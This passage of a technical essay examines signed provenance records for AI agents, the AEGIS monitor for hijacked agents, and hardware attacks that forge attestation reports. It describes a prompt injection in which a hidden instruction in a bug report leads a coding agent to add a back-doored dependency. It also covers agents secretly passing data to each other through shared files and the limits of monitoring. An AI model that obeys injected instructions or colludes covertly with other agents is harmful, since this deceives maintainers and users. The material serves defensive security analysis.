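Agents also choose their tools as they work, so nobody can list the approved chains in advance. Attestation covers code, but agents mostly exchange text, and one agent's output can change what another agent does without altering the other agent's software.

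### Accurate records of harmful acts

Suppose the bug report contains a hidden instruction for the coding agent to add a dependency that contains the back door. The agent, running the approved model on approved hardware, follows the instruction. All 212 tests pass because none of them checks for a back door. The agent publishes once, as the maintainer allowed.

All four records are then accurate, and every signature and quote is valid. The evidence could even do some harm if users took a hardware-backed signature to mean the package was safe.

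OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, told Infosecurity Magazine that wide adoption of TRACE would let people prove what AI agents "actually did". That is roughly right for actions that pass through the measured runtime, but a record doesn't show why the agent acted or whether the action was wise. It also can't show that the agent did nothing else, unless the agent had no way around the runtime. Omega is designed to prevent such bypasses by giving agents no direct network access.

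The records are still useful after such an attack. Record 1 contains a hash of the request, so if somebody kept the bug report, the auditor can show that the agent received exactly this text. If the machine evidence is sound, the cloud operator and the model's provider are also less likely to be to blame, so the auditor can concentrate on who wrote the bug report.

### AEGIS

Catching a misled agent requires comparing its actions with its job. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) built a system called AEGIS that does this on shared scientific computing clusters. It is meant to catch what they call a hijacked authorised agent, which has valid credentials and permissions but follows an attacker's instructions.

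AEGIS works in five steps:

1. The user, a template or a language model turns the job into a profile of permitted behaviour. The profile covers files, network addresses, tools, running time and memory, and the exchange of data with other agents.
2. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number in Slurm, the cluster's scheduler.
3. A small monitoring program in the Linux kernel records when the agent opens, reads or writes files, connects to the network or starts other programs.
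4. Every second, a collector on the machine signs a summary and sends it to a central verifier.
5. The verifier compares the summary with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the job down, cut it off from shared storage, suspend it, or end it and revoke its credentials.

The verifier also looks for patterns across agents. If one agent writes to a file and another soon reads it, they may be moving data secretly, even though each agent's behaviour looks harmless by itself.

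Li and colleagues tested four attacks. In two, the malicious instructions were in a file on shared storage or in a temporary folder that another user's job could write to. The third used a compromised tool. In the fourth, one agent left data for another to send out. AEGIS detected every attack in all three trials, after a median of about half a second.

The half-second detection time mostly reflects the test's timing, because each attack began midway through a one-second reporting interval. With a ten-second interval, detection took five seconds. By the time AEGIS detected an attack, a median of 50 to 519 bytes had left the machine, depending on the attack. That is very little scientific data, but a publishing token can be shorter than 50 bytes.

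In a separate simulation, AEGIS again caught all four attacks. Three simpler defences (network monitoring, file auditing and a strict sandbox) caught two each, and a system that analysed each agent's behaviour separately caught none. Removing any one of four specialised checks from AEGIS let one attack through, and a version that checked only file paths caught none. One of the specialised checks searches for known injection text, so the result depended partly on recognising familiar attacks. The developers chose both the attacks and the rules. Four attacks are also too few to show how AEGIS would handle an attacker who had studied it.

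AEGIS raised no false alarms across 42 actions in six harmless workflows, which is encouraging but not conclusive. If each action independently had a 7% chance of causing a false alarm, 42 actions would still produce none about one time in 20. Even a 1% rate would mean about three false alarms in a coding agent's job of 300 actions.

The verifier used less than 0.055% of the processor's time in the attack tests, but the monitoring itself made a stress test of continuous file reading take 28.3% longer. Li and colleagues regard this slowdown as a worst case. In simulations with a mixed workload, the total overhead rose from 1.1% with 10 agents to about 4% with 500.

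Despite the paper's title, AEGIS has no hardware anchor of its own. It assumes that the kernel, the collector and the scheduler are trustworthy. A TPM quote could show that the server started with the approved kernel and collector, but not that both stayed intact.

AEGIS also acts only after a violation. Publishing a package can take less than a second, and other programs may start to download it before anyone ends the job. A policy like Omega's, which checks a call before forwarding it, is better suited to actions that are hard to undo.

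Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS is only as good as its profiles, and recommend that people review them where security matters most. In the package example, even a careful profile can't keep a back door out of the one permitted release, and Omega's policies have the same limit.

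## Attacks that forge hardware evidence

A signed action record is only as trustworthy as the hardware report it relies on. In 2025 and 2026, several research teams produced validly signed reports with false contents for Intel and AMD server processors. Some extracted the key that signs the reports, while others left the key in the chip and changed the measurement it signed.

### Why a forged report is worse than a stolen credential

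Someone who steals the testing agent's SPIFFE certificate can pose as that agent for up to an hour, but can't use it to pose as the coding agent. The report about the real testing server is still accurate.

An attacker with an attestation key can forge the hardware's report. Suppose they use a laptop to sign a report that lists the approved firmware, kernel, runtime and model. The verifier finds that every measurement matches its reference value and signs an affirming result. An identity service then gives the laptop a certificate as the testing agent, or as any other agent it allows on such a machine. The laptop can now sign a record that all 212 tests passed when none ran, and the certificates lead back to the chip maker. Short-lived credentials don't help much, because the attacker can sign a new report every hour.

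Forging a measurement without the key has nearly the same effect as extracting the key, but the attacker needs the rigged machine for each report, whereas an extracted key can sign reports anywhere until someone revokes it.

TPM flaws, BMC flaws and relay attacks can also mislead a verifier. The attacks below are more serious for a maintainer who distrusts the cloud operator, because they break the protected memory meant to keep the operator out.

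### What server memory encryption leaves out

A processor with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP encrypts data before sending it to the memory modules, so a probe on the wires picks up only ciphertext. But the encryption is deterministic, which means the same data written to the same address always gives the same ciphertext.

In a toy version, the processor encrypts a number by adding a secret 40 and keeping the last two digits, so 7 always becomes 47. Someone who watches the wires and sees 47 twice knows that the same value was sent both times. If they can work out that the program wrote a 7 one of those times, they can recognise every later 7 without needing the secret. A randomised scheme would encrypt 7 differently each time.

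The encryption also lacks freshness, a guarantee that the data is the latest version. Suppose the processor replaces a 9, encrypted as 49, with a 0, encrypted as 40. If the write never arrives, the memory still contains 49, which decrypts to 9 without error.

Intel's earlier SGX for PCs had stronger protection. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, explains that the weaker encryption came as the memory SGX could encrypt grew from 512 MB to 1 TB. Processors also have rules to stop malicious software from reading or changing the ciphertext, but Wilke's dissertation shows that an attacker with brief physical access to the memory modules can bypass these rules. On SEV-SNP, this was enough to forge attestation reports.

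### WireTap and TEE.fail

WireTap and TEE.fail use an interposer, a small board between the processor and a memory module, to watch encrypted traffic. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its system software.

SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that WireTap extracted an SGX attestation key with less than $1,000 of second-hand electronics. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, puts the time needed at under 45 minutes. Intel (2025) says the method was specific to its third-generation Xeon servers, which use older DDR4 memory. The WireTap researchers used a forged report to join the test version of the Secret Network blockchain, which then sent them the secret seed that its protected machines share.

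TEE.fail followed four weeks later, in October 2025, and extended the attack to TDX and to DDR5, the memory in current servers. The equipment again cost under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for this kind of attack.

SGX and TDX attestation depend on a single Intel-signed program that holds a certification key for the machine. Chuang and colleagues recovered this key from a machine that Intel's attestation system rated "UpToDate", its highest status. With it, they could certify their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer. According to the Ritual essay, one of their forged TDX reports contained nonsensical measurements and still verified as UpToDate.

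The attack also undermined evidence about GPUs. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran a language-model application without protection while its attestation checks passed. To guard against substituted GPUs, Omega uses measured code in the confidential VM to check the GPU before sending it work. If the processor's report is false, the user can't know that this code ran.

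On AMD's SEV-SNP, Chuang and colleagues recovered an ordinary signing key, rather than AMD's attestation key, from a cryptography library inside a confidential VM. If the coding agent's runtime kept its signing key in such a VM, an attacker could still falsify the provenance chain by copying that key and forging action records directly.

### DDRop

WireTap and TEE.fail only observed memory traffic. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer that drops chosen writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old data. According to The Hacker News (*New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026), this is the first such active attack on DDR5 memory.

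The parts for one device cost $159 when the researchers built ten, not counting labour or development. The attacker needs brief physical access to the server once to install the device, and must also control the hypervisor and the server's start-up firmware (the BIOS). After installation, the attack runs entirely in software.

On TDX, the missing writes let the attacker's own confidential VM access protected memory, including the location where TDX stores that VM's launch measurement. De Meulemeester and colleagues replaced the measurement with one from a legitimate workload. When the VM requested a report, Intel's trusted firmware signed the false measurement. As with the Nikon camera, the attacker could get the device to sign false data without extracting the key.

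The forgery works in both TDX's default memory mode and a stronger optional mode. In the default mode, the researchers could also switch another customer's VM into debug mode, copy its memory in readable form and then restore the original data. Each attempt had a 50% chance of setting the debug flag. The VM's attestation status didn't change, so the customer would have had no warning.

DDRop also affects SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX, but the researchers report forged attestation only on TDX.

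### Software-only attacks on AMD SEV-SNP

Several attacks on SEV-SNP interfere with how a server starts, which lets a cloud operator forge attestation reports in software without having to open each server.

SEV-SNP uses a table that records who owns each page of memory and what they may do with it. A security coprocessor on the chip fills in the table during start-up, and the table then protects both itself and the confidential VMs. *Mior* (2026), from a team at ETH Zurich, describes how an attacker can divert the coprocessor's writes from main memory to a device. The start-up checks still pass, but part of the real table is left unprotected.

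The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that, in all 1,000 attempts, a team turned on debugging for a confidential VM that had it disabled, and could then read and change the VM's memory. The team also copied a harmless VM's launch measurement into a malicious VM, whose signed reports then described the harmless one.

Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, plus a device such as a graphics card. A GPU server already contains a suitable type of device, so the operator of the server that wrote the patch for version 2.4.1 might need nothing extra. The team tested one Zen 5 processor and considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected, but could not change the BIOS on those chips.

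*Mior* is one of a series of attacks on the same part of SEV-SNP. *RMPocalypse* compromised the whole table by overwriting just eight bytes during start-up. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) had already forged attestation reports by misdirecting the coprocessor's traffic, and *Mior* describes its own flaw as unrelated to AMD's fix for that attack. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) and *Staleus* (2026) found further ways to give the coprocessor false information about memory. Because so many separate flaws lead to similar results, an auditor shouldn't assume that the latest patch rules out further attacks.

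*SKYFALL*, from researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, leaks data instead of forging reports. AMD processors use a short hash of a memory address to guess where the data is in a fast cache. Different addresses can have the same hash, and privileged software can exploit this to sample data it isn't allowed to read. The team recovered a disk-encryption key from a confidential VM that they had altered to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. According to The Hacker News, they think a real attacker could step an unaltered VM to the same point. The attack might also expose a key that signs action records, but the team didn't demonstrate this.

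Intel's TDX software has also had critical flaws, which were among more than 200 vulnerabilities that Intel and AMD disclosed in November (Kovacs, 2026, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*).

### The dispute over threat models

Intel and AMD say they never promised to stop attacks on the memory wiring. After TEE.fail, Intel said it still considers such attacks out of scope, and SC Media reports that neither company intends to issue mitigations. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same reason for leaving another physical attack unfixed.

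AMD sometimes patches attacks that its threat model excludes. In December 2025, for example, it patched the physical attack described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. The threat model also excludes some attacks that need no physical access. According to AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels*, one of these is a malicious hypervisor spying on a VM through features for sharing cache and memory bandwidth.

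Critics reply that confidential computing is supposed to protect data from the cloud provider, which owns the servers and employs the technicians. De Meulemeester and colleagues write that an interposer could get into a server through rogue staff, tampering during delivery or access compelled by a government. Chuang and colleagues point out that chip makers rely on the operator for physical security, while many applications use the hardware specifically to avoid trusting the operator.

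The chip makers' documents support their position that they did not promise protection against physical attacks. Even Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* describes the promise as protection from attackers with full control of the system's software, which doesn't clearly include someone with a probe. But a customer who hears that the technology keeps out the cloud provider could reasonably think it also keeps out the provider's technicians. The critics' point matters more for provenance, because a physical attack can produce a false report that passes verification, whether or not the manufacturer promised to prevent it.

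The likelihood of such an attack depends on how well the building is secured. The Ritual essay notes that large cloud companies have armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance, so a stranger would struggle to install an interposer. It also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google and thinks it is a mistake to try to remove the host from the circle of trust. In Glaze's view, the technology is meant to make it too expensive to force a cloud company to hand over customer data. This seems a sensible goal for privacy, but it does little to help an auditor who suspects the operator itself of forging a test report.

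Mior is harder for AMD to exclude from its threat model. The researchers argue that AMD explicitly distrusts the BIOS, so the model still covers an attacker who modifies it.

### Patching and trusted status

| Attack | Where researchers showed it | Status of fixes |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | SGX on third-generation Xeon | None planned |
| TEE.fail | SGX and TDX on fifth-generation Xeon; SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | None planned |
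| DDRop | TDX, server SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Chip makers had advance notice, but the missing freshness is in the hardware |
| Mior | SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Security firmware dated 12 August 2026; firmware for server makers planned for December |
| SKYFALL | SEV-SNP on AMD EPYC servers | Microcode dated 12 August 2026; firmware for server makers planned for November |

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption of current processors with a microcode update. A fully patched server with "UpToDate" status can therefore still be vulnerable to the physical attacks.

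Software flaws are easier to fix, but customers have to get AMD's BIOS updates from their server makers. A dishonest operator might choose not to install them, so the verifier has to reject reports from older versions.

AMD makes such a rule enforceable by deriving each chip's report-signing key from both a secret root seed and the firmware version:

*key* = KDF(*seed*, *version*)

With a seed of 7, the toy KDF from the DICE example gives version 5 the key 43 and version 6 the key 68. If a bug in version 5 exposes its key, the owner can install version 6 and verifiers can stop accepting the old key.

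This recovery fails if the attacker has the seed. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the seed from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. In the toy example, an attacker who knows the seed, 7, can calculate 68 as easily as 43, and can sign reports that appear to come from a patched version the machine never ran.

### Revocation and allowlists

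Revoking a chip's certificate can stop the use of a key extracted from that chip, because every report forged with the key leads back to that certificate. But somebody has to notice the theft first, and the original server keeps working normally. A thief who forges only one important report may never attract attention. After a revocation, the attacker can use the same equipment to extract a key from another server.

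Withdrawing trust from the key would stop a server rigged for DDRop from passing verification, but the server would remain excluded even after someone removed the interposer, unless it received a new identity. For Mior, verifiers can reject the vulnerable firmware and still accept the machine once it is patched.

An allowlist is stricter because relying parties accept only named processors in places they consider secure. An attacker's own server then fails the check even if its key is valid. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects responded to TEE.fail by adopting allowlists or location checks.

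### Custody endorsements

A relying party can't list every acceptable processor if it uses large clouds that constantly change their hardware. The cloud operator can use a custody endorsement to vouch that a server is under its physical control.

The Ritual essay uses Google's ordinary confidential VMs to show why evidence needs the cloud provider's signature on the machine's location. Google publishes the firmware for these VMs, so someone can run it in a basement lab and get TDX evidence that looks the same as evidence from a Google data centre. The evidence doesn't include Google's signature on the machine's location.

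The essay compares several remedies:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement | Any operator, by signing an identifier that appears in the processor's reports | Optional, with tools not yet released when the essay appeared; no AMD equivalent |
| Azure's virtual TPM certificates | Microsoft | The processor measures Microsoft's own software layer, which outsiders can't match to its published source code |
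| AWS Nitro | Amazon, in the same signed document as the software measurements | No memory encryption, so Amazon is the only root of trust |
| Proof of Cloud | People who check the hardware in person | Slow, because someone has to verify every processor |

Intel's scheme looks most useful for a chain that crosses several companies, since a small hosting provider could sign endorsements in the same format as a large one. But according to the essay, operators have little reason to adopt it until Intel builds it into the attestation reports, because they might have to replace an early version. Ritual depends on this hardware, so it has a stake in a solution, though the essay applies the same criticisms to Ritual.

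In the package example, an endorsement would expose an attacker who extracted a key from a server at home and pretended the server was in a data centre. It wouldn't stop a cloud operator from endorsing a server it had rigged. It also wouldn't stop an insider who extracted a key from an endorsed server, because the forged reports could carry that server's identifier.

If the testing server's report turns out to be false, the auditor can still use the endorsement to identify which company claimed to control the machine, and ask that company for its access logs.

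### Replication across operators

The maintainer could reduce dependence on any one company by having three operators run the tests, since one honest operator is enough to produce a conflicting report. If each operator independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that all three are compromised is 0.05³, or 0.0125%.

Adding operators makes a leak more likely. If the source code must stay private and any compromised operator can read it, three operators with a 5% chance of compromise each create a 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, chance of a leak. The Ritual essay suggests multi-party computation, in which the operators work on pieces of the data without any one of them seeing the whole, but warns that this slows the work and adds network traffic.

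Replication works much better for the tests in record 3 than for the patch in record 2. Three honest servers should get the same results on the 212 tests, apart from the occasional unreliable test, while three honest language models may well write different patches. The operators also need to be independent, because one intruder might be able to compromise all three if they use the same vulnerable firmware.

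### Tamper-resistant hardware

Better hardware could address the physical attacks directly. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes secure enclosures for AI accelerators. A tamper-evident enclosure shows whether someone has opened it, while a tamper-responsive one can permanently disable the accelerator before an attacker extracts its secrets.

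They consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying past work across many devices, because widespread tampering would be hard to hide. An auditor investigating version 2.4.1 needs more than that, because one rigged server is enough, so someone would have to inspect that particular machine. The enclosure would also have to cover the server's main processor and memory, because WireTap, TEE.fail and DDRop targeted them.

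Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in protection would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. Adding enclosures to existing machines would be faster, but might make it easier for an attacker to separate the protection from the accelerator.

The Ritual essay describes longer-term research into open-source processors and into signing chips based on PUFs, which regenerate a key when needed instead of storing it. Such a chip would have no stored key to steal, but it wouldn't by itself prevent an attack like DDRop, which doesn't need the key. Preventing that kind of attack would also require memory encryption with freshness. Chuang and colleagues say that combining strong guarantees with very large memories needs more research.

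### Records signed before the discovery

When an auditor learns that a key was compromised, they have to decide which of its old signatures to believe. Accepting all of them would let in forgeries, but rejecting all of them would discard genuine work, as happened to Nikon's photographers.

Suppose the testing server signs record 3 on 3 June. On 15 July, an engineer finds an interposer in the server, and the data centre's logs show that a technician opened the server on 20 June. If a transparency service issued a receipt for record 3 on 3 June, the record predates the only known opportunity for the attack. The record is probably safe to accept if the access logs are complete and nobody tampered with the server before delivery. Records registered between 20 June and 15 July are doubtful.

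A record dated 3 June is doubtful if no outside source confirms the date, because an attacker with the key could have created and backdated the record in July. Even with an old receipt, a record is doubtful if the server was already compromised when it signed the record.

It is harder to choose a cutoff date for a flaw that affects a whole product line, and the date of disclosure is not a safe choice. AMD's security firmware for Mior is dated 12 August, but the details of the attack became widely known only in November. TechSpot's *AMD's TPM implementation includes two high-severity flaws* (2026) reports that fixes for the TPM flaws that became public in August had been available since May. A skilled attacker could have studied either update to find the flaw before most verifiers knew about it, or found it independently years earlier.

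Intel's endorsement scheme allows recovery through a factory reset, which gives the server a new identifier and invalidates endorsements of the old one. Reports forged under the old identity then fail verification, but so do genuine reports from before the reset. To use the genuine reports, an auditor needs copies of the old endorsement and the verifier's result, both dated by an independent source, and a reason to believe that the server was uncompromised at the time.

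If the key behind record 3 remains in doubt, the auditor can still check some of the record's contents. The registry's log shows when version 2.4.1 arrived. If the maintainer kept the patched code and it matches the hash in the record, someone can rerun the 212 tests on a different machine. A pass would show that the code can pass the tests, but not that the testing agent ran them in June.
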